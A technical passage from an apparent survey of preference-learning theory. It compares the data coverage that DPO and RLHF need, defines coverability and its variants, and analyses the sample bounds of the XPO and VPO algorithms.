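DPO and the older two-stage RLHF target the same optimum, but Song and colleagues argue that they need different coverage. They define *global* coverage as a finite $C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\Pi)$. Their weaker *local* condition bounds the largest density ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

The negative result for DPO uses three responses, of which $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ produces only the first two. Suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of those two by 0.01 each. DPO expresses reward estimates through the policy's probabilities, so both probabilities are also too low, and the third response receives the remainder. At $\beta=0.11$, this is about 9% of the probability. Because $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ never produces this response, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's value is $-\infty$, even though the fit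 on the data is excellent.

Song and colleagues prove that if the fitted reward in two-stage RLHF is bounded by $R'$, the trained policy stays within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is therefore enough for the data to cover the policies within that divergence. The loss is then at most of order $C_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $C_{\mathrm{local}}$ is the largest density ratio among those policies and $\epsilon$ is the mean squared error of the reward on the data.

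The infinite loss in this separation cannot occur with an actual language model, which gives every response some positive probability, but the loss can still be large. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gave the third response a probability of $10^{-30}$, putting 9% there would add about 0.64 to the penalty, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The positive result is also weaker than it seems when $\beta$ is small. In the toy case with $R'=1$, the ball has a radius of about 18, while the most extreme policy is only 6.9 away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the ball contains every policy and local coverage is the same as global coverage.

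RLHF avoids DPO's failure because it combines a bounded reward with a KL penalty computed on the model's own responses, not merely because it is online. DPO's penalty acts only on responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could output arbitrarily large values. They also show that DPO would have the better guarantee if all policies outside the ball were first removed from $\Pi$.

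They conjecture that coverage of $\pi^*$ alone is not enough even for RLHF, because KL is too weak to induce pessimism. The example with the two rare responses nearly confirms this. Given the same fitted reward, two-stage RLHF with a KL penalty computes exactly the policy that failed in that example, even though $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ covers the safe alternative with a ratio of 2. However, the example scores policies by plain reward, while the conjecture concerns the regularized objective.

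Song and colleagues also added the missing KL penalty to DPO. Their hybrid method, HyPO, samples responses from the current model during training to estimate and penalize its KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. On the same summarization task, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the divergence fell from 69 to 49. The gain fits the theory, but the experiment did not measure coverage, and a stronger penalty might have helped for other reasons.

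"Online" in their title refers to these fresh samples, which have no preference labels. A learner can use them to measure how far its model has drifted, but in the toy case they would contain no information about whether B is better than A. Finding that out requires labels for responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ almost never gives.

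## Coverability: the best coverage that any data distribution could give

The concentrability of 1,000 in the toy case reflects a poor choice of data. A dataset with equal shares of A and B would have a coefficient of 2, and nothing in the problem rules out such a dataset. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked what the mere existence of good data implies for a learner that has to collect its own. They introduced coverability, which takes the all-policy concentrability and replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with the best distribution anyone could choose. For a single prompt,

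$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_{\mu}\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sup_{y}\;\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

The infimum runs over all probability distributions on responses, including those that no policy in $\Pi$ could produce.

Coverability depends only on the problem and the policy class, not on any dataset. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gave B a probability of $10^{-30}$ instead of 0.001, concentrability would rise from 1,000 to $10^{30}$, but coverability would stay at 2, provided $\Pi$ still contained both the policy that always answers A and the one that always answers B.

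The reference policy can still affect coverability indirectly, because theorists often build $\Pi$ from it. Suppose $\Pi$ contains only the KL-regularized optima for rewards between 0 and 1, at $\beta\approx0.11$. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)=10^{-30}$, no policy in $\Pi$ would give B a probability above about $10^{-26}$, and coverability would be barely above 1. The problem would be easy, but only because the KL penalty makes B not worth finding.

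Xie and colleagues proved that a low coverability coefficient is enough for an optimistic algorithm to have low regret, even if it never identifies the distribution with the best coverage. An optimistic algorithm plays the policy that looks best under the most favourable estimates consistent with its data. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,T\log N}$, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of steps, where $N$ is the number of candidate functions for predicting future reward.

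### A sum over responses

The definition involves a search over all distributions, but the search has an exact answer. Let $m(y)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(y)$ be the largest probability that any policy in the class gives to $y$. Then

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi) = \sum_y m(y).$$

Xie and colleagues call the right-hand side cumulative reachability. The proof takes two short steps:

1. Take any $\mu$ whose ratios are all at most $C$. Then $\pi(y)\le C\mu(y)$ for every policy, so $m(y)\le C\mu(y)$. Summing over $y$ gives $\sum_y m(y)\le C$, so no distribution can beat the sum.
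2. Let $\mu^*(y)=m(y)/\sum_{y'}m(y')$. For every policy, $\pi(y)/\mu^*(y)$ equals $\sum_{y'}m(y')$ times $\pi(y)/m(y)$, and the last factor is at most 1. So $\mu^*$ attains the sum.

The best distribution thus samples each response in proportion to the highest probability that any policy in the class assigns it. In the toy case, the class contains every policy on A and B, so $m(A)=m(B)=1$. The sum is 2, and $\mu^*$ samples A and B with probability 1/2 each. Half of the pairs drawn from it contain both A and B, so getting 11 informative comparisons would take about 22 labelled pairs, compared with about 5,500 from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

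In general reinforcement learning, a learner cannot compute $\mu^*$ because it depends on how the environment responds to actions. In text generation, however, the next state is just the text with one more token, and the formula for $\mu^*$ involves only $\Pi$, not the unknown reward. A learner could therefore in principle compute $\mu^*$ before collecting any labels, but this would require maximizing over all policies separately for each possible response.

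### What makes the sum small

If 1,000 policies each put probability 0.01 on a response that no other policy gives and 0.99 on a response they all share, the shared response contributes 0.99 to the sum and each unique response contributes 0.01, so coverability is $0.99+1{,}000\times0.01=10.99$. If every policy instead splits its probability equally between its unique response and the shared one, coverability is $0.5+1{,}000\times0.5=500.5$. Coverability is higher in the second case because the policies overlap less, even though the numbers of policies and responses are the same.

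Coverability has several crude upper bounds. It is at most the number of possible responses, because no term in the sum exceeds 1. It is also at most the number of policies, because $m(y)$ is at most the sum of the probabilities that the policies assign to $y$. Finally, it is at most $C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\Pi)$, because $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is one of the distributions over which the infimum is taken. If $\Pi$ consists of KL-regularized optima for bounded rewards, coverability is therefore at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$.

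These bounds are rarely useful for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, and the exponential bound grows very quickly as $\beta$ shrinks. In their work on exploratory preference optimization, Xie and colleagues point out that coverability can be much smaller than these bounds if the policies in the class are highly correlated or random enough.

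Shared structure can also keep coverability small. Suppose every policy chooses one of 10 points to make, then words it using the same distribution over a million phrasings. For each point, the phrasings together contribute only the largest probability that any policy gives to that point, so coverability is at most 10. If the policies could also choose their phrasings freely, it could reach 10 million. This is a one-step case of an invariance that Xie and colleagues prove for sequential problems. In their example, an Atari game, the learner sees raw pixels but a small number of hidden states determines what happens. Coverability is then at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions, however many screens there are.

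The number of prompts drops out for a similar reason. In the definition that Xie and colleagues use for preference learning, $\mu$ is a distribution over prompts and responses together, so it can put extra weight on prompts where the policies disagree. The same proof then gives

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(y\mid x)\Big],$$

an average over prompts instead of a maximum. If the policies disagree as in the 500.5 example on one prompt in 100 and agree exactly on the others, coverability is only about 6.

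Coverability can be large. If a class contains, for each of $N$ responses, a policy that always gives that response, its coverability is at least $N$. Fine-tuning can make a large network output almost any short text, so the class of all its weight settings probably has an extremely large coverability. A bound in terms of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is informative only for a more restricted class, and language model architectures are not designed to provide this restriction.

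Coverability is also not always smaller than concentrability. Suppose $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ writes 100 tokens, choosing each from two options with equal probability, and a policy in $\Pi$ may move each of these probabilities anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. Each of the $2^{100}$ responses then has a largest probability of $0.55^{100}$, so the coverability, which is the sum of these values, is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. The concentrability of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same because $\mu^*$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so by this measure the reference policy already supplies the best possible data. The gap between the two coefficients is large only when $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ underweights responses that some policy in the class favours.

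### Single steps and whole responses

Xie and colleagues define coverability for problems with $H$ steps, in which each action leads to a new state. In place of $\pi(y)$ they use the occupancy $d_h^\pi(s,a)$, the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. Each step has its own distribution $\mu_h$, and the coefficient is the worst over all steps:

$$C_{\mathrm{st}}(\Pi)=\max_{h}\sum_{s,a}\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}d_h^{\pi}(s,a).$$

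This is state-action coverability. Trajectory coverability instead compares the probabilities of complete sequences of states and actions, and it can be far larger. For example, a game might have 20 moves, each left or right, and a state that records only how many moves the player has made. If $\Pi$ contains every fixed plan, state-action coverability is 2, because each step has one state and two actions. Trajectory coverability is $2^{20}$, or about a million, because there are $2^{20}$ plans and some policy follows each of them with certainty.

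For a language model, the two coefficients are equal, as are the per-step and whole-trajectory versions of concentrability. At the last step, the state and action make up the whole response, so the sum over them is the sum over responses. Earlier steps cannot have a larger sum, because the probability of a partial response is the sum of the probabilities of its continuations, and the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima.

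Xie and colleagues also note this equality, although their formula for state-action coverability uses one distribution for all steps. Taken literally, that formula adds up the sums for the separate steps and can be up to $H$ times as large. The equality is exact if each step has its own distribution, as in the 2022 definition.

The distinction matters for algorithms built on DPO, which learn from the probabilities of complete responses. Xie and colleagues expect these algorithms to need trajectory coverability in general, which would give the algorithms poor bounds for the left–right game. For text, the state-action coefficient is as large as the trajectory coefficient, so the two requirements are the same.

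### Weaker conditions that fail online

Offline, a pessimistic learner needs data that cover only $\pi^*$. Xie and colleagues observe that the matching online condition, that some distribution covers $\pi^*$, holds in every problem and so can't distinguish easy problems from hard ones. The distribution can be $\pi^*$ itself, which gives a ratio of 1. For example, if one of 1,000 responses has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, this single-policy coverability is 1, but a learner that tries responses one at a time needs about 500 tries on average, even if every label is correct. An online learner has to do this search itself, whereas whoever collected the offline data has already done it.

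A subtler weakening asks the data to expose wrong value estimates, without having to cover every response. In a problem with several steps, the learner fits a function $f_h(s,a)$ that predicts the total reward still to come after action $a$ in state $s$, if all later actions are the best ones. The Bellman error measures how far its predictions are from being consistent with each other:

$$\delta_h(s,a)=f_h(s,a)-\Big(r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

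A function with no Bellman error anywhere predicts the optimal values exactly. Generalized concentrability is the smallest $C$ such that, for every candidate $f$ in the learner's class and every policy in $\Pi$, the expected squared Bellman error of $f$ under the policy, summed over steps, is at most $C$ times its value under the data distribution. It never exceeds ordinary concentrability and can be much smaller if the class of candidates is small. If applying a Bellman update to any candidate gives another candidate (a condition called completeness), offline learning can succeed with a number of samples polynomial in $C$, the number of steps and the logarithm of the number of candidates.

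A small coefficient of this kind for the best distribution is not enough in the online setting. Xie and colleagues prove this with a binary tree. The learner goes left or right at each of $H$ steps, and exactly one path earns a reward of 1 at its final step. At each step, a candidate function predicts a value of 1 for a single state-action pair and 0 for all others. The data distribution follows the rewarded path.

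Every wrong candidate then has a Bellman error of size 1 somewhere on that path. A candidate without such an error would have to predict 1 at the last step, because the reward there is 1, then at the step before, and so on back to the root. Only the correct function does this. A wrong candidate's squared errors therefore add up to at least 1 under the data and at most $H$ under any policy, so the coefficient is at most $H$.

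With 20 steps, the coefficient is at most 20, but there are $2^{20}$ paths, and each attempt reveals only whether that one path gives a reward. Finding the right path with probability 0.9 takes about 940,000 attempts. More generally, by the theorem, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially in the coefficient, even with two actions and a complete class of candidates. Ordinary coverability in this tree is $2^{20}$, so it does reflect the difficulty.

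A distribution can be good at exposing mistakes and still be hard to find. An attempt on the rewarded path rules out all wrong candidates at once, but an attempt anywhere else eliminates very few of them, so the learner's predictions can be wrong repeatedly.

Xie and colleagues cautioned that their construction relies on adding up errors over steps. A wrong candidate may err on the rewarded path at one step and elsewhere at another, and the sum does not distinguish the two. They did not know whether the lower bound would still hold if the data had to cover the errors at each step separately.

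This caveat does not avoid the problem when a whole response counts as one action, because there is then only one step. Suppose one of $N$ responses has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, and each candidate reward function assigns the reward of 1 to a different response. Under a distribution that always gives the response whose true reward is 1, every wrong candidate has a squared error of 1. No policy can produce a larger average error, so the coefficient is 1, but the learner still has to search through the $N$ responses.

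### Coverage on average, by policies the learner can run

Chi-square coverage improved on the largest ratio in the offline setting by averaging the density ratio under the policy. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, do the same for coverability. They also require the data to come from a mixture of policies in $\Pi$, so that a learner could collect them by picking one of these policies at random each time. If $p(y)$ is the probability of $y$ under such a mixture, the L1-coverage of the mixture is

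$$\Psi_\varepsilon(p)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)+\varepsilon\,\pi(y)}\right],$$

and L1-coverability is the smallest value that any mixture achieves. At $\varepsilon=0$, the expression is the chi-square coverage of the policy that the mixture covers worst. A positive $\varepsilon$ caps every ratio at $1/\varepsilon$, which limits the influence of responses that the mixture almost never gives.

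The cap has a price. For any error $g$ between 0 and $B$, Amortila and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]\le 2\sqrt{\Psi_\varepsilon(p)\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[g^2]}+\Psi_\varepsilon(p)\,\varepsilon B.$$

The first term is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the offline analysis, up to a factor of 2. The second term does not shrink with more data, so $\varepsilon$ must be small compared with the target accuracy.

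Amortila and colleagues prove that L1-coverability is at most $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. Restricting the data to mixtures of policies could have made it larger, since $\mu^*$ need not be such a mixture. In the 10.99 example, $\mu^*$ gives the shared response a probability of 9%, whereas every policy, and hence every mixture, gives it 99%.

For a single step, the argument is short. Suppose an opponent picks policies at random with weights $q$, and the learner may choose its mixture after seeing those weights. It copies them, so that $p(y)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim q}[\pi(y)]$. The average ratio is then at most

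$$\sum_y\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim q}[\pi(y)^2]}{p(y)}\le\sum_y\frac{m(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim q}[\pi(y)]}{p(y)}=\sum_y m(y)=C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi).$$

The minimax theorem implies that the learner does equally well if it chooses first, so some fixed mixture achieves this bound against every policy.

Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage*, average in another way. They keep $\mu$ unrestricted and replace the largest ratio with a $p$-th moment, where $p$ is now a number:

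$$C_p(\Pi)=\inf_\mu\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_y\mu(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)^p.$$

For $p=2$, this is the chi-square coverage that the best distribution gives the worst-covered policy. The examples show how far the coefficients can differ:

| Policy class | Coverability | L1-coverability, $\varepsilon=0$ | L1-coverability, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $C_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All policies on A and B | 2 | 2 | 1.96 | 2 |
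| 1,000 policies, 0.01 on own favourite | 10.99 | 10.99 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 policies, 0.5 on own favourite | 500.5 | 500.5 | 46 | 266 |
| 1,000 policies, 1 on own favourite | 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 1,000 |

In the second row, the cap reduces the coefficient from 10.99 to 1.89 and adds an error of only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the third row, it adds an error of up to 0.46, which makes the bound useless. Comparing L1-coverability with $C_2$ in the second row shows the effect of restricting the distribution to mixtures of the policies. An unrestricted distribution can give the favourites 24% of the probability, while a mixture gives them 1%.

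The main attraction of L1-coverage is computational. If the learner knows how the environment works and has a distribution $\mu$ with concentrability $C$, it can build a good mixture one policy at a time. In each round, it adds the policy that maximizes the expected value of

$$\frac{\mu(y)}{\sum_{i<t}\pi_i(y)+C\mu(y)},$$

which is large for responses that $\mu$ covers and the earlier policies neglect. Each round is an ordinary policy optimization problem with this quantity as the reward. After $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, the mixture has an L1-coverage of at most $6C\log(2/\varepsilon)$. None of this needs preference labels, so for text the learner could build its mixture before asking an annotator anything. It would still need a suitable $\mu$ and a way to optimize over the whole class.

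When the environment is unknown, Amortila and colleagues alternate between fitting a model of it and computing a mixture for the fitted model. They prove that on the order of $H^8C_{\mathrm{cov}}^3\log|\mathcal{M}|/\varepsilon^4$ episodes are enough, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of candidate models, and they expect a better analysis to lower these powers. They also give a method that does not fit a model, but it relies on pushforward coverability, which replaces the policies' probabilities with those of moving from one state to the next. In text generation, each token determines the next state, so this coefficient equals the number of possible texts and the guarantee is vacuous.

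Liu and colleagues show that $C_p^{1/p}\le C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and claim a tighter regret bound for the optimistic algorithm from the 2022 work, with $C_p^{1/p}$ in place of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. For the 1,000 policies in the last row, $p=2$ would reduce the factor under the square root from 1,000 to about 32. That reduction cannot be right, because this class is an ordinary bandit problem with 1,000 actions, for which the dependence on $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is already optimal up to logarithmic factors.

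Their proof drops the missing factor by treating $\sum_y\sqrt{\mu(y)}$ as a constant. For a uniform distribution over $N$ responses, this sum is $\sqrt N$. The step also requires $p\ge2$, although they state the result for all $p\ge1$. At $p=1$ the coefficient is 1 for every class, so the stated bound would not depend on coverage at all.

Restoring the sum removes the improvement in general. Each term in the definition of $C_p$ is at most the whole, so $m(y)\le C_p^{1/p}\mu(y)^{(p-1)/p}$ for the best $\mu$. Adding over responses gives

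$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\le C_p^{1/p}\sum_y\mu(y)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

Their argument produces the factor on the right-hand side. The $p$-th moment therefore gives a valid bound when the sum is finite, but this bound is never smaller than the one coverability gives.

Liu and colleagues also try to make partial coverage work. They split $\Pi$ into policies close to some chosen policy and the rest. A distribution must cover the close policies well, and a second coefficient measures how far the others are from that distribution. They argue that the right split always gives a better bound than $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, but no split does when $\Pi$ consists of 1,000 policies that each always give a different response. Every policy is then as far as possible from every other, so the close group contains either one policy, which makes the second coefficient infinite, or all of them, which brings back the original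 bound. A split can help only if the policies outside the close group still put most of their probability on responses that the group covers.

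## Exploratory preference optimization: a sample bound that scales with coverability

Low coverability means that good data exist, but an online learner still has to collect them. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), an algorithm from 2024, collects them by adding one term to the DPO loss. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs grows with coverability, however badly $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ covers the policy class.

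### One extra term in the DPO loss

XPO follows the online protocol, starting with $\pi_1=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In round $t$, the learner draws one response from its current policy $\pi_t$ and another, $\tilde y_t$, from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The annotator's label makes one of them the preferred response $y_t^+$ and the other the rejected response $y_t^-$. The learner then computes

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\left\{\alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i)\;-\;\sum_{i\le t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^-)}\right)\right\}.$$

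The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first sum is new and favours policies that give low probability to the responses drawn from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With $\alpha=0$ the algorithm is online DPO, except that the second response comes from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

It may seem odd to push a model away from the responses of its reference policy, some of which may be good. The reason lies in the closed form of the optimum. Writing $V^*=\beta\log Z$ for the best attainable value, the closed form says that

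$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=r(y)-V^*$$

for every response $y$. Averaging over responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and rearranging gives

$$V^*-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The left-hand side is the gain from replacing the reference policy with the best one. Every other policy in $\Pi$ is also optimal for some reward function, and the same calculation gives the gain that would be available if that reward function were the true one. This implied gain is larger when the policy's log-probability on reference responses is lower. XPO is therefore optimistic in the sense that, among policies that fit the labels about equally well, it picks the one with the largest implied gain. The learner then either gets that gain or produces the overrated responses and learns of the mistake from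 their labels.

In the toy case, suppose that $\Pi$ contains the optimal policies for all rewards between 0 and 1. The first pair almost certainly compares A with itself, so the DPO loss is $\log 2$ for every policy. The extra term then selects the policy with the least probability on A. That policy answers B 90% of the time, so from round 2 on most pairs contain both A and B. XPO would make the same choice if B were the worse response, and would then learn from the labels that B is worse.

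### The guarantee and its factors

The theorem rests on two assumptions, besides Bradley–Terry labels. The first is that $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*$. The second is that for every policy in $\Pi$ and every response,

$$\left|\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right|\le\frac{V_{\max}}{\beta}.$$

If $\Pi$ consists of optima for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the assumption holds with $V_{\max}\le R_{\max}$, because the log ratio is $(r-\beta\log Z)/\beta$ and both terms in the numerator lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. A wider class can require a larger $V_{\max}$. For example, a policy that gives probability close to 1 to a response with probability $10^{-30}$ under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ has a log ratio of 69, which requires a $V_{\max}$ of at least 6.9 at $\beta=0.1$. The assumption also bounds the log ratio from below, so it excludes the policy that always answers B, whose log ratio on A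 is minus infinity.

Under these assumptions, and with a suitable $\alpha$, the policy $\hat\pi$ that XPO returns satisfies with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out an absolute constant. The 2024 preprint and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 state the same bound.

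The number of comparisons grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ because of the $\sqrt{1/T}$ factor, and $\log|\Pi|$ is the usual term for fitting one candidate out of many. $V_{\max}+R_{\max}$ bounds the error in a policy's implied reward on a single response. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ arises because the sigmoid is flat at large reward gaps, so labels give little information about their exact size. Coverability replaces the $C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\Pi)$ that appears in guarantees for passive exploration.

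Without the constant and the factors of $\log T$ and $\log(1/\delta)$, the required number of comparisons is

$$T\approx\frac{(V_{\max}+R_{\max})^2\,e^{4R_{\max}}\,C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $R_{\max}=V_{\max}=1$, $\log|\Pi|=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a coverability of 2, the sample bound is about 437,000. Replacing coverability with a reference-policy ratio of 1,000 raises the bound to about 218 million.

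These two numbers are more meaningful relative to each other than on their own. Restoring the logarithms with $\delta=0.05$ raises the first from 437,000 to roughly 590 million, even if the unknown constant is 1. In the toy case, 11 well-chosen comparisons were enough to identify the better response with 95% confidence. The theorem describes how the number of samples needed grows, but it would be a poor guide to a labelling budget.

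The bound has no explicit factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, although such a factor is unavoidable for online DPO on some problems with a coverability of at most 2. This allows $\beta$ to be small, and a small $\beta$ turns the guarantee into one about plain expected reward $J$. Since the KL penalty is never negative, any policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

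No policy in the toy case has a KL divergence above 6.9, so at $\beta=0.01$ the last term is at most 0.07.

Coverability can also overstate the number of comparisons needed, because it ignores what can be learned about one response from labels on others. In their appendix, Xie and colleagues prove a more general theorem that replaces coverability with the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC). The SEC sums, over rounds, the ratio of the squared error on new data to the squared error on all earlier data. When the second response comes from a fixed policy, the SEC is at most of order $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log T$. When rewards are linear in $d$ known features, the SEC is about $d$ regardless of the number of responses, and the number of comparisons needed grows like $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

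### How the proof uses optimism

Let $\hat r_\pi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ be the reward implied by a policy, and let $e_\pi=\hat r_\pi-r$ be its error. The value of $\pi$ is the average of $r-\hat r_\pi$ under $\pi$. For $\pi^*$, this difference equals $V^*$ on every response, so its average can just as well be taken over responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Subtracting one value from the other gives

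$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\beta\log\pi(y)-\beta\log\pi^*(y)\big]}_{\text{missing optimism}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,\tilde y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e_\pi(y)-e_\pi(\tilde y)\big]}_{\text{error on the policy's own pairs}}.$$

The first term is the true available gain minus the gain implied by $\pi$, so it is negative when $\pi$ is too optimistic. The second is the average error in the predicted reward gap on the pairs XPO collects while playing $\pi$.

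For $\pi=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the toy case, the second term is zero because both responses have the same distribution and the average errors cancel. The whole shortfall of 0.25 therefore comes from missing optimism. More labels on pairs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would reduce an error that is already zero on average, whereas the extra term in XPO acts directly on the missing optimism.

A policy that is too optimistic makes the first term negative but the second one large. In round $t$ the second term concerns pairs from $\pi_t$, while the learner has only fitted pairs from earlier policies. Coverability bridges this gap, because it limits how often a new policy can favour responses that all earlier policies rarely gave. Up to logarithms, the average of the second term over rounds is at most

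$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot(\text{average squared error on earlier pairs}).$$

The sum of the missing optimism and the squared-error term is nearly the quantity that XPO minimizes, with the squared error in place of the DPO loss. This sum is zero at $\pi^*$, because $\pi^*$ has the right amount of optimism and predicts every reward gap correctly. At the policy that XPO picks, the sum can therefore exceed zero only by a statistical error, which shrinks as labels accumulate.

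The remaining step is to choose $\alpha$ to balance two terms. The coverability term grows with $\alpha/\beta$, while the statistical error term, about $\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{T}$, shrinks. Setting $\alpha/\beta$ to $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/(T\,C_{\mathrm{cov}})}$ makes both equal to $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log|\Pi|/T}$, apart from the reward factors. The decomposition requires the closed-form identity to hold for each response separately. It does for text, but not when actions have random consequences, so the theorem covers only problems with deterministic transitions.

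### A weak bonus and a hard minimization

The right $\alpha$ depends on the number of rounds and on $C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)$, which nobody knows for a neural network. This $\alpha$ is also very small, about 0.000025 in the toy case with 437,000 comparisons and the theorem's constant set to 1. A bonus this weak hardly distorts the estimates. Once most pairs contain both A and B, it raises the fitted probability that B beats A by about 0.02 percentage points.

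But a weak bonus is slow to correct a misleading first label. The first label that compares A and B favours A with probability 27%, in which case XPO switches to the policy with the lowest probability of B, about one in ten million. The bonus alone would take about 17,000 rounds to outweigh that label. In practice XPO recovers sooner, because the second response is B about once in 1,000 rounds and these comparisons usually favour B. A delay of a few thousand rounds is small compared with 437,000, so it does not contradict the theorem.

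The theorem assumes that the loss is minimized exactly over $\Pi$, which gradient descent may fail to do. In the same example, after 17,000 rounds without another B, a policy that usually answers B would have the lowest loss, but gradient descent from the current model would not find it. B has a probability of one in ten million, so making it slightly more likely barely changes $\log\pi(A)$, and the gradient of the bonus is almost zero. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is not convex, even for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features up to normalization. For such policies, the DPO loss is convex until the optimistic term is added. They expect the minimization to become harder as $\beta$ approaches zero, the case in which the statistical guarantee is most valuable. Still, the loss is differentiable and can be used to train a language model, unlike the constrained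 optimization problems in most earlier optimistic algorithms.

### Why one response comes from a fixed policy

If both responses came from $\pi_t$, an optimistic learner could switch to a new response without finding out whether it is better. A policy that answers B 99.99% of the time and A otherwise would compare B with itself in nearly every pair and compare A with B only about once in 5,000 rounds, so the learner could overrate B for a long time. Drawing the second response from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ makes almost every pair informative. According to Xie and colleagues, sampling both responses from $\pi_t$ can prevent adequate exploration at small $\beta$ even when $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ has good coverage.

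The proof also uses the fixed policy as the baseline for measuring the implied gain and as a way to cancel the part of the reward that can't be learned from comparisons. Neither use requires a good policy, and the theorem holds for any fixed choice. Xie and colleagues also allow some samplers that change over time, such as one that picks a past policy at random. The bonus then lowers the probability of the learner's own earlier responses.

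Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, arrived at nearly the same loss independently and published it in the same week. Their algorithm, VPO, starts from the reward model instead of the policy. It fits a reward $r$ by minimizing

$$\ell(r)-\alpha\,\max_\pi J_\beta(r,\pi),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss on the labels and $J_\beta(r,\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ when $r$ is the reward. Adding a constant to $r$ would increase the second term without changing the fit, so VPO requires the average reward under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ to be zero. Substituting the closed form then turns the problem into the DPO loss plus

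$$\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big].$$

With $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ this is the bonus of XPO, up to scaling. Reversing its sign gives a pessimistic method for offline data.

The important difference is that VPO draws both responses from $\pi_t$. For rewards linear in $d$ features with a parameter vector of length at most $C$, Cen and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

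$$e^{2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\,d\,T},\qquad \kappa=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

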